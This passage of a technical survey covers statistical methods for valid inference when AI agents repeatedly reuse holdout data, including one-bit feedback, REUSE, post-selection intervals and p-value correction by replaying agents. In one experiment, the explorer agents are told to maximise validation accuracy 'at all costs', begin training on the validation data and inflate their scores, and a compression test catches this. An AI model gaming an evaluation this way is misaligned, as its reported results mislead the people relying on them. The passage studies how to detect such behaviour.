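4. When B reaches zero, it stops answering.

An analyst whose model does not overfit learns only that it does not overfit. The noise makes the answers differentially private, which means that replacing any one case in the holdout would barely change the probability of any answer. The analyst can therefore learn little about any one case from the answers, however they are later used.

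The holdout that Thresholdout needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of queries, but it is large to begin with. For answers accurate to within 5 points on 1,000 queries, with a budget of ten, the theorem requires about 69 million held-out cases. Testing each of the 1,000 models on its own fresh sample would take about 2.1 million. Thresholdout needs less data than fresh samples only in far longer searches. For a million queries, it needs about 112 million cases, while fresh samples would take 3.5 billion. Dwork and colleagues chose simple constants over the tightest ones, so the method may work with less data than the theorem requires, but the guarantee would no longer apply.

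Dwork and colleagues report that Hardt and Ullman, and later Steinke and Ullman, proved a limit on how many queries can be answered. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no computationally efficient method can accurately answer more than about n² adaptive queries on n cases from an adversary who knows the population behind the data. For 10,000 cases the limit is about 100 million queries, far more than an agent makes in one search. Thresholdout can exceed the limit because its guarantee is weaker. It gives new information only about models that overfit.

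### Counting the possible feedback

A simpler method is to restrict the evaluator's feedback and count the possible sequences of replies. Suppose an agent's search depends on the holdout only through these replies. Someone could then, in principle, run the agent on every possible sequence without opening the holdout and list the resulting models. That list is fixed in advance, so the formula applies, with K equal to the length of the list.

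The table shows the margin of error for the last of 50 models scored on the same 5,000 cases.

| Reply for each model | Models that could arise | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| None until the end | 50 | 2.8 points |
| "Improved" or "not improved", stopping after 7 improvements | about 14 million | 4.7 points |
| "Improved" or "not improved", no limit | 2^49, or about 560 trillion | 6.1 points |
| Score to the nearest point | about 10^98 | 15.2 points |
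| Exact score | about 10^181 | 20.5 points |

These are worst-case limits, and actual errors are usually much smaller. But the table shows why rounding the scores helps much less than withholding them.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested the rule on AI agents with a limit of seven improvements. Their evaluator stores the best score so far and tells the agent only whether the new model beat it. The search ends after 50 models or 7 improvements. The first model always counts as an improvement because there is no earlier score to beat. The positions of the other six improvements among the remaining 49 models are enough to describe the path to the seventh, and there are 13,983,816 ways to place them.

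Bertran and colleagues divide the 5% error rate equally among the seven possible improvements. At the first improvement only one history is possible, so the margin is √(ln(2 × 7 / 0.05) / 10,000), or 2.4 points. The margin grows to 3.9 points at the fourth improvement, where 18,424 histories are possible, and to 4.7 points at the seventh. The researcher must fix the limits of 50 and 7 beforehand, because choosing them after reading the log would invalidate the count.

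Hoeffding's inequality also gives wider intervals than necessary for accurate classifiers, whose scores vary less from sample to sample. A bound designed for yes-or-no outcomes shrank the last interval for an image classifier with 94% accuracy from 4.7 points on either side of the score to 2.5 points below and 2.0 above. On all five classification tasks, the accuracy on untouched data was inside the interval. The intervals hold for all improvements at once, so if two of them do not overlap, the later model is better.

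On eight tasks, from census data to language modelling, agents with one-bit feedback did as well on untouched data as agents that saw full scores, or slightly better. Bertran and colleagues ran each condition three times, so they could have missed small differences. One bit may have been enough because the agents chose mostly between quite different strategies and only needed to know which was better.

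The idea comes from Blum and Hardt. Their original mechanism, the Ladder, returns a rounded score when a submission beats the previous best by a clear margin and otherwise repeats the old score. Each new record makes the next one harder to reach, so random lists set very few records and the majority vote fails. When Blum and Hardt reran a real Kaggle competition with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams, the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as the original leaderboard.

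The count assumes that only one search uses the holdout. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), a Ladder leaderboard needs about M times as much data when one participant has M accounts. The same applies to a team of ten agents that share notes but keep separate records of the best score. Keeping one record for the whole team avoids the increase, because all submissions then count as one search.

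The alternative to counting is to use fresh data. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, requires a new sample for every candidate, drawn after the agent has finished editing it. With 50 candidates and a margin of 4.7 points, this takes about 1,700 cases per candidate, or 86,000 in all, while the one-bit rule takes 5,000. If only the final model's accuracy matters, a single test on about 840 fresh cases gives the same margin. The one-bit rule is therefore most useful when decisions during the search must be sound, or when nobody can collect new data.

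### REUSE

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents REUSE, a procedure for making sound decisions while an agent improves itself. In each round, the agent proposes up to K changes to the current system. REUSE compares each changed system with the current one on the same fixed cases and promotes the best of those that pass a test. The agent learns which change REUSE promoted, if any, but sees no scores.

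The test uses only the cases where the two systems differ. If the change is no improvement, the new system wins each of these with probability at most one half. The p-value is the chance that a fair coin, tossed once for each of these cases, gives at least as many heads as the new system has wins.

REUSE has to make that p-value extremely small, because it allows for every history that could have led to the current comparison. In round t, after p earlier promotions, each comparison gets the error rate

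δ(t, p) = α × 1/[t(t+1)] × 1/[(p+1)(p+2)] ÷ [C(t−1, p) × K^(p+1)]

Here α is the error rate for the whole run, and C(t−1, p) is the number of ways to place p promotions among the earlier rounds. The factor K^p appears because each promotion could have gone to any of K candidates, and the remaining K covers the candidates in the current round. The two fractions divide α among all rounds and all numbers of promotions. Each adds up to 1, so the sum over every possible comparison is at most α. With α = 0.05, the chance that REUSE ever promotes a change that is not an improvement is at most 5%, however the agent searches.

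Suppose the agent is in round 50, after 3 promotions, with 8 candidates per round. Then

δ = 0.05 / (2,550 × 20 × 18,424 × 4,096) ≈ 1.3 × 10^(−14)

Sun and colleagues show that the smallest gain REUSE can reliably detect is about √(2d·ln(2/δ)/n), where d is the share of cases on which the two systems differ. With n = 10,000 and d = 10%, that gain is 2.6 points. The systems differ on about 1,000 cases, so the new one has to win about 628 and lose 372. A single one-sided test planned in advance would need a lead of only about 0.5 points.

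Choosing one candidate per round on separate development data, and testing only that candidate on the holdout, lowers the smallest detectable gain to 2.2 points. The remaining loss of sensitivity comes mostly from the history of promotions and is hard to avoid. For a broad class of rules that promote a change when its measured gain exceeds a threshold, Sun and colleagues prove that the threshold must rise at about this rate. If it rises more slowly, an agent that sees only the decisions can collect useless features that scored well by chance, much like the majority-vote attacker, and eventually combine them into a change that is falsely promoted.

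### The REUSE experiment

Sun and colleagues compared REUSE with seven other promotion rules. In each of 200 rounds, a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, proposed up to 8 improvements to a program that predicts the type of forest on a plot of land. They ran each rule 30 times with 2,000 evaluation cases and 30 times with 10,000. They then measured every promotion on 50,000 untouched cases and counted it as false if it brought no gain there.

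The table shows five of the rules. "Elite" imitates evolutionary search by starting each round from one of the four best systems so far, and it keeps any change with a higher score. The Bonferroni rule divides 5% by the 1,600 possible comparisons.

| Promotion rule | Real gain, 2,000 cases | False promotions, 2,000 cases | Real gain, 10,000 cases | False promotions, 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
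| Best score of 8 | 7.04 points | 75 of 390 | 7.19 points | 71 |
| Elite | 6.72 points | 89 of 429 | 6.85 points | 59 |
| Test at the 5% level | 6.45 points | 4 of 193 | 7.23 points | 3 |
| Bonferroni | 2.35 points | 0 of 38 | 6.90 points | 0 |
| REUSE | 7.02 points | 0 of 97 | 7.19 points | 0 |

The share of false promotions fell from 20.7% under Elite to zero under REUSE, with no loss of real gain compared with the best rule. The error allocation explains only part of this result, because REUSE also screened its proposals on 20,000 development cases and sent only promising ones to the evaluation set. In ten further runs on 2,000 cases, it used the evaluation set about four times per run. When Sun and colleagues instead tested a candidate in every round, REUSE still made no false promotions, but it made only 1.0 promotion per run on 2,000 cases, compared with 1.3 for Bonferroni.

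The Bonferroni correction also led to no false promotions, although its guarantee does not cover an adaptive search. In this experiment, most false promotions seem to have come from picking the best of many noisy scores rather than from adaptation by the agent. A stronger agent, or one that combined candidates that scored well by chance, might adapt more to the evaluation set.

REUSE also computes a lower limit on the total improvement, which is valid but very cautious. In the ten further runs, the limit averaged 0.74 points, while the real gain was 6.4. The limit is the sum of one pessimistic estimate per promotion. Sun and colleagues note that comparing the final system directly with the starting one can give a much tighter limit.

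Promoting the best of 8 scores with no correction led to a final system as good as REUSE's. Most of the false promotions did little harm, and after 200 rounds on 2,000 cases the system's score overstated the real gain by only 0.43 points. That may be acceptable to someone who only wants a good system, but not to someone who wants to report which changes helped, since nearly one in five of the promoted changes did not.

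### Why reused benchmarks mislead less than they could

Large studies of human researchers also found less overfitting than the theory allows. Bertran and colleagues summarise two from 2019. Recht and colleagues followed the original procedures to build new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled images that researchers had reused for years. Models scored clearly lower on the new images, but those that had done better on the old test sets mostly did better on the new ones too. The drop therefore probably had a cause other than reuse, such as harder images. Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final rankings in more than 100 Kaggle competitions and found little sign of substantial overfitting.

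Agent benchmarks can collect such evidence routinely. Zou and colleagues record the difference between validation and test improvement for each of their 324 agent runs, but they take its absolute value, which hides whether the validation score was too high or too low.

Researchers have proposed several explanations, which can all be true at once:

- Competing models make similar mistakes. Suppose two models are equally accurate and disagree on 5% of 10,000 cases. The chance difference between their scores then has a standard error of 0.22 points. If both were 84% accurate with unrelated errors, it would be 0.52 points.
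- Many tasks have more than two possible answers, which makes attacks like the majority vote less effective.
- People often use a score only to check whether a new model clearly beats the old one. Blum and Hardt point out that such people are in effect following the Ladder.
- Good strategies are simple to describe, so little information about the test set can get into them.

None of these ensures that a particular search is safe. Bertran and colleagues also cite a 2025 reanalysis by Schneider and colleagues of automated tuning, in which a program searches for a model's best settings. Overfitting to the validation data was common and usually mild, but sometimes severe enough that the chosen settings did worse than the defaults.

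### A test by compression

Bertran and colleagues tested the last explanation directly, which is possible with agents because a fresh copy of an agent remembers nothing of earlier runs. Their experiment used three agents, all running Claude Opus:

1. An explorer improved a model over as many as several hundred attempts, seeing its score on the validation data each time.
2. A compressor read the explorer's log and wrote a description of the best strategy, at most 64 or 32 tokens long. A token is a word or part of a word.
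3. A reproducer received only this description and the training data, wrote its own program and trained a model.

The reproducer should be able to repeat the explorer's success from a short description if that success came from a good general strategy, but not if it came from quirks of the validation cases. Those quirks do not fit into 32 tokens, and the reproducer has no access to the cases.

The researchers repeated steps 2 and 3 for each of the explorers' 41 improvements across eight tasks. With descriptions of either 64 or 32 tokens, the reproducer came within 5% of the explorer's score, or beat it, in 38 of the 41 cases. In one language-modelling example, 16 tokens were enough, but performance collapsed at 8, when the description lost details such as the batch size. Reproducers with no description did only about as well as the explorer's first attempt, so the descriptions carried useful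 information.

The researchers then tried to make the method fail. They let explorers read the validation cases and told them to "maximize validation accuracy at all costs". On several tasks they also shrank the validation set, to as few as 200 images, or added wrong labels. The explorers soon began training on the validation data. In 38 of 102 improvements, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on untouched data.

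| | Reproduction failed | Reproduction succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Validation score inflated by more than 10% | 38 | 0 |
| Not inflated by more than 10% | 6 | 58 |

With descriptions of 128 tokens, the test caught all 38 inflated results (100% sensitivity) and passed 58 of the other 64 (91% specificity). These rates apply to blatant cheating. The 5% tolerance is too wide for the small gains that most searches produce. If an explorer scores 80%, a reproducer that scores 76.2% still passes, so up to 3.8 points could be inflated.

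A model with a short description can still owe its score to luck. The best of 1,000 coin-flip classifiers can be described by its random seed number alone, and a fresh agent given that number would reproduce the inflated score. But only 1,000 such descriptions exist, which limits the inflation to 2.3 points on 10,000 cases.

Information about the validation cases for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet may also have leaked through the language model's training text, because Bertran and colleagues drew those cases from the standard evaluation sets. Their untouched data came from the same sets, so comparing the two would not reveal such a leak. The gene-expression task does not have this problem because the researchers simulated its data, and reproduction succeeded there at all four improvements.

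### The formal guarantee for short descriptions

Counting also gives a guarantee for the compression test. If a description has at most B tokens from a vocabulary of V tokens, at most V^(B+1) descriptions exist, and the margin is

√([(B+1)·ln V + ln(2/δ)] / 2n)

With 32 tokens, a vocabulary of 50,000 and the largest validation set in the experiments (50,000 cases), the margin is 6.0 points. With 5,000 cases it is 19 points. An ordinary interval for a model with 82% accuracy, tested once on 50,000 cases, extends only 0.3 points on either side.

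The bound is loose because it counts every string of 32 tokens, including gibberish, as a strategy the compressor might have written. Bertran and colleagues suggest giving each description a share of the error rate according to how likely a language model is to write it. If typical descriptions took 4 bits per token instead of nearly 16, the margin on 50,000 cases would fall to about 3 points. The researcher would have to fix those probabilities before seeing the validation data. It is an open question how to construct them for agents' descriptions.

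The guarantee also covers only the reproducer's model, but people usually want to use the explorer's. A researcher who still has about 510 untouched cases can test the explorer's model directly and get the same 6-point margin.

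## What can be inferred when the same data chose the model?

A holdout helps only if the researcher set it aside before the search began. Often an agent has already read the whole file, or the dataset is too small to divide. Post-selection inference methods give valid tests or intervals for a model chosen with the same data.

### Simultaneous and conditional validity

Suppose a search can report any of several candidates. Candidate k has a true value θ_k and a confidence interval CI_k, and S is the candidate that the search reports. The intervals are simultaneously valid if, in at least 95% of samples, all of them contain their true values at once:

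P(θ_k ∈ CI_k for every k) ≥ 95%

The reported interval is then safe however the search chose it. The Bonferroni correction gives this guarantee. The intervals are conditionally valid if the error rate also holds within the group of samples that led to each report:

P(θ_k ∈ CI_k | S = k) ≥ 95% for every k

Simultaneous validity and conditional validity each ensure that the reported interval contains its target value in at least 95% of samples. But simultaneous validity does not ensure conditional validity, as Neufeld and colleagues show with simulations of 90% intervals.

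The 0.85% coverage mentioned earlier, for the best of 100 candidates with no effect, is close to the value of about 0.6% from a simple calculation. An ordinary interval can contain the true value only if the largest of the 100 estimates is below 1.645 standard errors, which has a probability of 0.95^100. In another simulation, one candidate had a true effect of four standard errors and the others had none.

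| Datasets | Coverage of ordinary 90% intervals | Coverage of Bonferroni 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| All | 85.2% | 98.3% |
| The right candidate won | 93.6% | 100% |
| A wrong candidate won | 0% | 81.1% |

These figures imply that the right candidate won in about 91% of datasets. In the other 9%, a candidate with no effect won because its estimate was unusually large. The Bonferroni interval missed the true value in 19% of those datasets, almost twice the intended rate.

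Neufeld and colleagues consider conditional validity the better goal. If officials test several programmes and adopt the one with the best result, a Bonferroni interval is overconfident precisely when they chose the wrong one. However, the conditional guarantee can be so strict that it leaves almost no power, and Neufeld and colleagues accept that a weaker goal may be more realistic in those cases. Someone who runs thousands of searches may care only about the overall error rate, but someone about to spend money on one reported winner has more reason to want the conditional guarantee.

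### One interval for every possible regression

*Valid Post-Selection Inference* (Berk, Brown and colleagues, 2013) develops simultaneous confidence intervals for linear regression when the same data are used to choose the variables. As in the earlier example of schooling and wages, a coefficient's meaning depends on the other variables in the model. Suppose a shop wants to predict who will buy an expensive gadget. Younger people may be less likely to buy than older people overall, but more likely to buy than older people with the same income. The age coefficient may then change sign when income is added to the model, and both coefficients can be right because they measure different things.

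Each model therefore has its own coefficients. If the search drops income, the coefficient of income is not zero in the selected model. It does not exist there. The selected model also does not have to be correct. Berk and colleagues define the true coefficients of a model M as

β_M = (X_M′X_M)⁻¹ X_M′μ

where X_M contains the values of the chosen variables and μ the expected outcome for each case. These are the coefficients that the researcher would get by fitting the same variables to outcomes without noise, so they give the best linear approximation that those variables allow. An interval for such a coefficient describes an association within that approximation and supports no causal claim.

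With p variables, each one appears in 2^(p−1) models, so there are p × 2^(p−1) coefficients, or 10,485,760 for 20 variables. Berk and colleagues give each of them the interval

estimate ± K × standard error

and make K large enough that, in 95% of samples, no estimate in any model is more than K standard errors from its true value. The selected estimate cannot be further off than the worst one, so the interval is valid after any choice of variables. It allows for a formal algorithm, a glance at a plot, or a change of mind that nobody recorded. K depends on the values of the predictors but not on the outcomes, so a computer can find it by simulating noise. The 2013 software could do this for up to about 20 variables.

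When the variables are uncorrelated, K grows like √(2 log p). With unfavourable correlations, it grows like a multiple of √p, and Berk and colleagues prove that the worst-case multiple is between 0.64 and 0.87. An older method by Scheffé covers every linear combination of the variables, so its constant is an upper bound on K. The table gives 95% values of K when the researcher knows the size of the noise.

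| Variables | Model fixed in advance | Uncorrelated variables | Scheffé's ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.96 | 2.57 | 3.33 |
| 20 | 1.96 | 3.02 | 5.60 |
| 100 | 1.96 | 3.47 | 11.15 |

With 20 variables, the intervals are 1.5 to 2.9 times as wide as ordinary ones. A Bonferroni correction for all ten million coefficients would give a K of 5.86, which is above the ceiling because the correction doesn't account for how much the models overlap.

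The extra width is unnecessary if the search chose its model for reasons unrelated to significance, but the full K is needed if it picked the model with the most significant coefficient. Berk and colleagues call this "significance hunting", and it is close to what an agent does when prompted for the most statistically compelling finding.

Researchers can reduce K by ruling out models before they see the outcomes. If they allow at most three of the 20 variables in a model, only 3,820 coefficients remain, and a Bonferroni correction brings K down to 4.36. Fixing the variable of interest and letting the search choose only the controls may help much less. Berk and colleagues construct a case in which the variable of interest has a small correlation with every control, and K still grows like 0.64√p. In a randomised trial the treatment is nearly uncorrelated with the controls, so the choice of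 controls distorts the inference less.

The guarantee assumes normally distributed errors with constant variance, an estimate of that variance that is independent of the estimated coefficients, and a fixed list of variables for one fixed outcome. It therefore does not cover an agent that drops outliers, switches to another outcome or creates a variable that is not on the list.

### White's Reality Check for a logged search

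For candidates of any kind, such as forecasting methods, researchers can use the Reality Check, which the econometrician Halbert White proposed in 2000. It tests the null hypothesis that no candidate beats a benchmark, and it needs a record of how every candidate performed on every case:

1. Compute each candidate's average gain over the benchmark and note the largest.
2. Draw a new sample from the same cases at random, with replacement, and compute the gains again. For data collected over time, draw blocks of neighbouring cases.
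3. Subtract each candidate's original gain from its new one, which leaves only chance variation, and note the largest remainder.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thousands of times. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the largest remainder is at least as big as the largest original gain.

If the candidates are the 1,000 coin-flip classifiers from the earlier example, the remainders are typically about as large as the winner's five-point lead, so the p-value is not small. The method also accounts for similarity among the candidates. If all 1,000 were nearly identical edits of one script, their scores would rise and fall together, and a score of about 52.6% on 1,000 cases would be significant, while the Bonferroni correction would still require a little over 56%.

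The Reality Check treats the log as a fixed list, which is wrong for an adaptive search. The majority vote of 1,000 random answer lists, described earlier, scores about 57% on 10,000 held-out cases, 14 standard errors above its true accuracy of 50%. Adding the vote to the log as candidate 1,001 does not help, because the resampling never rebuilds the vote from the resampled cases. The largest remainder in each resample would typically be a little over three standard errors, far below the vote's 14, so the p-value would be practically zero.

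### Conditioning on the selection

Conditional methods measure how extreme a result is among the results that would pass the selection rule. Suppose a researcher reports an effect only when its z-score, the estimate divided by its standard error, exceeds 1.96. If the true effect is zero, z exceeds 1.96 with probability 0.025 and exceeds 2.2 with probability 0.0139, which is the ordinary one-sided p-value for a z of 2.2. But only z-scores above 1.96 are reported, so the corrected p-value is 0.0139 / 0.025, or 0.56. This means that more than half of reported null effects would have a z-score of at least 2.2.

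The reported z-scores follow a truncated normal distribution, because the selection rule cuts off everything below 1.96. This distribution also gives confidence intervals for the true effect, measured here in standard errors.

| Observed z | Ordinary p-value | Corrected p-value | Ordinary 95% interval | Corrected 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 0.014 | 0.56 | 0.2 to 4.2 | −13.2 to 3.7 |
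| 3.0 | 0.0013 | 0.054 | 1.0 to 5.0 | −0.8 to 4.9 |
| 4.0 | 0.00003 | 0.0013 | 2.0 to 6.0 | 1.7 to 6.0 |

The correction barely changes the interval when the result is far above the threshold, but a result just above it gives an interval so wide that it is almost useless, because accounting for selection leaves little information in the data for inference. Neufeld and colleagues cite a proof by Kivaranovic and Leeb that the average width of such intervals can be infinite.

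The same calculation works for the best of several independent candidates, with the runner-up's score as the threshold. If the best coin-flip classifier has a z-score of 3.24 and the next one 2.95, the corrected p-value is 0.0006 / 0.0016, or about 0.38.

The method also works for the lasso, a form of regression whose penalty on the size of coefficients sets many of them to exactly zero. When the variables are uncorrelated and on the same scale, the lasso gives a variable a positive coefficient if its covariance with the outcome exceeds the penalty, which replaces 1.96 as the threshold.

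When the variables are correlated, whether one stays in the model depends on the others. The outcomes that lead to a given set of kept variables, with given coefficient signs, are those that satisfy a set of linear inequalities. If we vary one estimate and hold the rest of the data fixed, the inequalities reduce to a lower and an upper limit for that estimate, so it follows a normal distribution truncated to that range. Neufeld and colleagues credit this result to a 2016 paper by Lee and colleagues. It assumes normal noise and a penalty fixed in advance. Tuning the penalty by cross-validation adds conditions that the formula omits.

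Other researchers have derived such conditions for regression trees, clustering and several other procedures. Each derivation takes time and covers only one procedure.

### Dividing the information in each measurement

If there is only one measurement per candidate, the researcher cannot split the rows, but can split each measurement into two parts. Neufeld and colleagues call this data thinning. Suppose a measurement Y is normal with mean μ and a known variance σ². The researcher picks a fraction ε, draws a random number ζ with mean zero and variance ε(1−ε)σ², and computes

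Y_sel = εY + ζ and Y_inf = Y − Y_sel

The search uses only Y_sel, and the test uses only Y_inf. Both are built partly from Y, which gives them a covariance of ε(1−ε)σ², but the added noise cancels it. They are therefore independent, so an ordinary test on Y_inf is valid after any search of Y_sel. With ε at one half, the intervals are √2 times as wide as ordinary ones, the same as after splitting the rows in half.

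Thinning depends on the assumed distribution being close to the true one. If the researcher assumes half the true variance, the two parts have a correlation of one third, and the selection bias partly returns. Neufeld and colleagues saw this kind of problem in gene-expression data from 1,000 cells of a single type. They sorted the cells into two clusters and tested 1,000 genes for differences between the clusters, expecting to find none. Thinning gave better p-values than reusing the data, but they were still too small, probably because the counts did not follow the assumed distributions.

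Data fission allows the two parts to be dependent, as long as the researcher can calculate the distribution of one given the other. It can therefore handle yes-or-no data, which cannot be thinned. For example, a researcher could flip each answer with a known probability, let the search use the flipped copy, and test on the original answers with a formula that accounts for the information in the copy. Such formulas can be difficult to work with, and standard software does not cover them.

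Both methods discard the information that the search left unused in its part of the data. Randomised selection recovers this information. The search chooses a model using a noisy copy of the data, and the researcher then tests it on all of the original data, conditional on that choice. In the earlier example, suppose the researcher reports an effect when z plus a random number with a standard deviation of 1 exceeds 1.96. The corrected p-value for a z of 2.2 falls from 0.56 to 0.12, because the noise turns the sharp cutoff into a gradual one. However, the noise will sometimes suppress a strong result and let a weak one through. Each selection rule also needs its own formula, as in the lasso case.

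### Effects from a graph that the data chose

Causal discovery algorithms take a table of data and return a graph whose arrows show which variables affect which others. Researchers then often use the same data to estimate the size of the effects. *Valid Inference After Causal Discovery* (2022) is about this practice, which involves model selection because the graph determines which variables to adjust for, so each effect is a coefficient from a selected model. If the algorithm draws an arrow only when an association is significant, the estimates along its arrows are also biased upward, like the z-scores above 1.96.

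Ten variables allow about 4 × 10^18 graphs without loops, far too many to correct for one by one. But if the researcher estimates each effect with a linear regression of one variable on another, adjusting for some of the remaining eight, there are only 10 × 9 × 2^8, or 23,040, possible coefficients. A Bonferroni correction for that many coefficients replaces the multiplier 1.96 in a 95% confidence interval with 4.74, and the resulting intervals are valid for whatever graph the algorithm returns.

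The intervals are for coefficients, and a coefficient measures a causal effect only if the graph is right. If an arrow points the wrong way, the interval will usually still contain the coefficient, but the coefficient will not measure a causal effect. Correcting for selection does not remove this risk.

### Why agents defeat most of these methods

Simultaneous intervals require a list of candidate models, and conditional inference requires a description of the samples that would lead to the same choice. An agent that writes its own code provides neither. Gunsilius and colleagues note that its selection rule is only implicit in a language model's billions or trillions of parameters. Thinning works with any search method, but it requires a known distribution for the measurements and must be applied to everything the agent can read about the outcomes, including summaries in other files.

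A researcher can restore the list of candidate models by restricting the agent to a fixed menu. When Gunsilius and colleagues gave GPT-6-Luna a menu of 108 regressions, a Bonferroni correction would have raised the critical value from 1.96 to 3.50. The resulting intervals would have been valid even under the instruction to switch to the most negative result, because simultaneous validity does not depend on how the agent chooses from the menu. However, the agent cannot find a model outside the menu.

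Another approach is to learn the selection rule by rerunning it. Markovic, Taylor and Taylor (2019), in *Inference after black box selection*, did this for algorithms that choose variables for a regression:

1. They split the data summary into the estimate for one selected variable and a remainder that is independent of it.
2. They replace the estimate with many other values, keep the remainder fixed, and rerun the whole algorithm each time.
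3. They record whether the algorithm selects the variable again, and fit a curve for the probability of selection at each value of the estimate.
4. They multiply the normal distribution of the estimate by this curve and use the result to compute p-values and intervals.

In the example with a cutoff of 1.96, the curve would jump from zero to one at the cutoff, and step 4 would reproduce the truncated normal. For other algorithms, the curve can have any shape. Markovic and colleagues applied the method to procedures that rerun the lasso on many random subsamples and combine the results. Earlier conditional methods could not handle these procedures.

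In *Black-box Selective Inference via Bootstrapping*, Liu, Markovic-Voronov and Taylor (2022) rerun the algorithm on datasets drawn with replacement from the original and train a neural network to predict when it makes the same choice as before. They tested the method on a simulated clinical trial with 50 treatments, none of which worked. In the second stage, the treatment with the best first-stage average received a quarter as many patients as it had in the first. Ordinary intervals computed from both stages together missed the true effect far too often. Intervals from the second stage alone and from the new method both had the intended 90% coverage, but the new method's were shorter because they also used the first-stage patients.

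Liu and colleagues used about 3,000 reruns. In the experiment by Miao and colleagues, an agent's analysis cost $1.68 and took 15 minutes. At that rate, 3,000 reruns would cost about $5,000 and take 750 hours of running time, although many agents could work at once.

The main obstacle is that both methods assume the choice of model depends on the data only through a summary statistic, a short list of numbers that the researcher must name in advance. For the lasso, these are the covariances of each variable with the outcome. The summary and the estimate must also be approximately jointly normal. An agent can react to anything in the file, such as an outlier, a misspelled column name or a gap in one site's records, so two datasets with the same covariances can lead it to different models. Gunsilius and colleagues conclude that the only summary guaranteed to contain everything an agent's choice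 depends on is the full dataset.

Another problem is that drawing data with replacement repeats some rows. An agent may notice the duplicates and delete them or distrust the file, which it would not have done with the original data.

Gunsilius and colleagues also describe a 2025 method by Liu and Panigrahi that needs no summary statistic but does need simulated datasets in which the null hypothesis is true. A hypothesis such as "the minimum wage does not affect teenage employment" does not specify the missing values, outliers and other columns that could influence the agent, so the researcher would have to invent them.

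*A Leakage Bound for Confidence Sets after Black-Box Selection* (Banerjee, 2026) gives a guarantee that does not depend on how the search works. The chance that an ordinary 95% interval misses the true value is at most 5% plus a measure of how much the selected model reveals about the data used to compute the interval. That measure is zero if the researcher tests the model on separate, independent rows. By a standard inequality, it is at most √(I/2), where I is the information that the selected model carries about those data, measured in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

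To keep the total error below 10%, I must be at most 0.005, or less than a hundredth of a bit. A data-driven choice between two equally likely models can carry one bit, so the bound is too weak to be useful for an agent that has read the full dataset. It is more useful when the search uses only a very noisy version of the data.

Gunsilius and colleagues also rerun the agent, but they correct only the p-value of the reported analysis. For this they need only an estimate of how much more often the agent chooses that analysis when its p-value is small, not a summary statistic or simulated null data.

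## Can rerunning the agent correct its p-value?

An agent starts each run without memory of earlier ones, so we can give a fresh copy the original prompt and a different dataset and see which analysis it chooses. We can't find out what a human researcher would have chosen with different data, because they can't forget the data they saw. The agent also delivers its final analysis as a program, which anyone can easily run on other data. Gunsilius and colleagues use these two properties to estimate how much the agent's choice depended on the result, and adjust the p-value accordingly.

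### The selection multiplier

Suppose the agent reports analysis q with a p-value of u. If the null hypothesis is true and somebody fixed q in advance, q gives a p-value of u or less in a share u of all datasets. After a search, conditional validity requires us to look only at the datasets on which the agent would have chosen q. The corrected p-value is the share of those datasets on which q gives u or less:

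corrected p = P(p_q ≤ u | agent chooses q)

By Bayes' rule, this equals

corrected p = u × P(agent chooses q | p_q ≤ u) / P(agent chooses q)

Gunsilius and colleagues call the fraction the selection multiplier. It is how often the agent chooses q when q looks at least this favourable, divided by how often it chooses q overall. If the result doesn't influence the choice, the multiplier is 1 and the reported p-value needs no correction. If the agent is twice as likely as usual to choose q when q looks at least this favourable, the corrected p-value is double the reported one.

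In a simple example, an agent has two analyses available and reports the first with probability 1 − p, where p is the first analysis's own p-value. Otherwise it reports the second. If the first null hypothesis is true, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the agent reports the first analysis half of the time. The chance that it does so and that p is at most u is u − u²/2. Dividing by one half gives

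corrected p = 2u − u²

At u = 0.05 this is 0.0975, so a nominal 5% test wrongly rejects in 9.75% of the datasets on which the agent reports it. The correction changes a reported p-value of 0.025 to 0.049.

*Selective inference is easier with p-values* (Sood, 2024) gives the general formula. If s(x) is the probability of reporting an analysis whose p-value is x, the corrected version of a p-value p is the area under s from 0 to p, divided by the area from 0 to 1. For example, if a journal publishes only results with p-values up to 0.05, a published p-value of 0.04 becomes 0.04 / 0.05, or 0.8. Sood proves that the formula works for the p-values researchers commonly use, such as those from t-tests and permutation tests, but the selection rule must be known.

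Nobody knows s for a coding agent. To correct one reported p-value, however, we need only two numbers: the probability a₁ that the agent chooses q when its p-value is at most u, and the probability a₀ that it chooses q when the p-value is larger. Then

corrected p = u·a₁ / [u·a₁ + (1 − u)·a₀]

### How the replay works

The procedure has six steps:

1. The agent analyses the full dataset and reports q, its p-value u and a program that runs q. It also describes its statistical model and null hypothesis in a fixed format.
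2. A script draws many random subsamples, for example 200 of 2,000 participants, and runs the agent's program on each.
3. The script sorts the subsamples into favourable ones, where q gives a p-value of u or less, and unfavourable ones, where it gives a larger value.
4. A fresh copy of the agent analyses each subsample once, using the original prompt, and commits to a description of its own analysis.
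5. The copy then reads the original description and decides whether the two analyses have the same model and null hypothesis. Differences in wording or code do not count.
6. The researcher computes the share of matches among the favourable subsamples (a₁) and among the unfavourable ones (a₀), and puts both into the formula.

Sorting the subsamples before replaying the agent avoids most of the replays. If the reported p-value is 0.0123 and the null hypothesis is true, only about one subsample in 80 is favourable, so replaying the agent on random subsamples would waste nearly all the runs. Running the program takes much less time than replaying the agent. In some experiments, the agent took up to 157,000 times as long to choose an analysis as its program took to run. Gunsilius and colleagues also use a small pilot to decide how to divide the replays between the two groups, which cut the number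 they needed by a factor of three to five.

Rerunning the agent only on the original data would not be enough to correct its p-value. GPT-6-Luna chose the same immigration analysis in 13 of 20 such reruns, but these reruns show only how much its choices vary by chance, not how they depend on the result.

The replays also have to look like ordinary assignments. In early experiments, agents noticed that the sample size in the codebook did not match the file and spent part of their analysis trying to explain the difference. Gunsilius and colleagues therefore update such figures for each subsample and give every copy its own folder, with no sign of the other runs.

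### Why subsamples and not bootstrap samples

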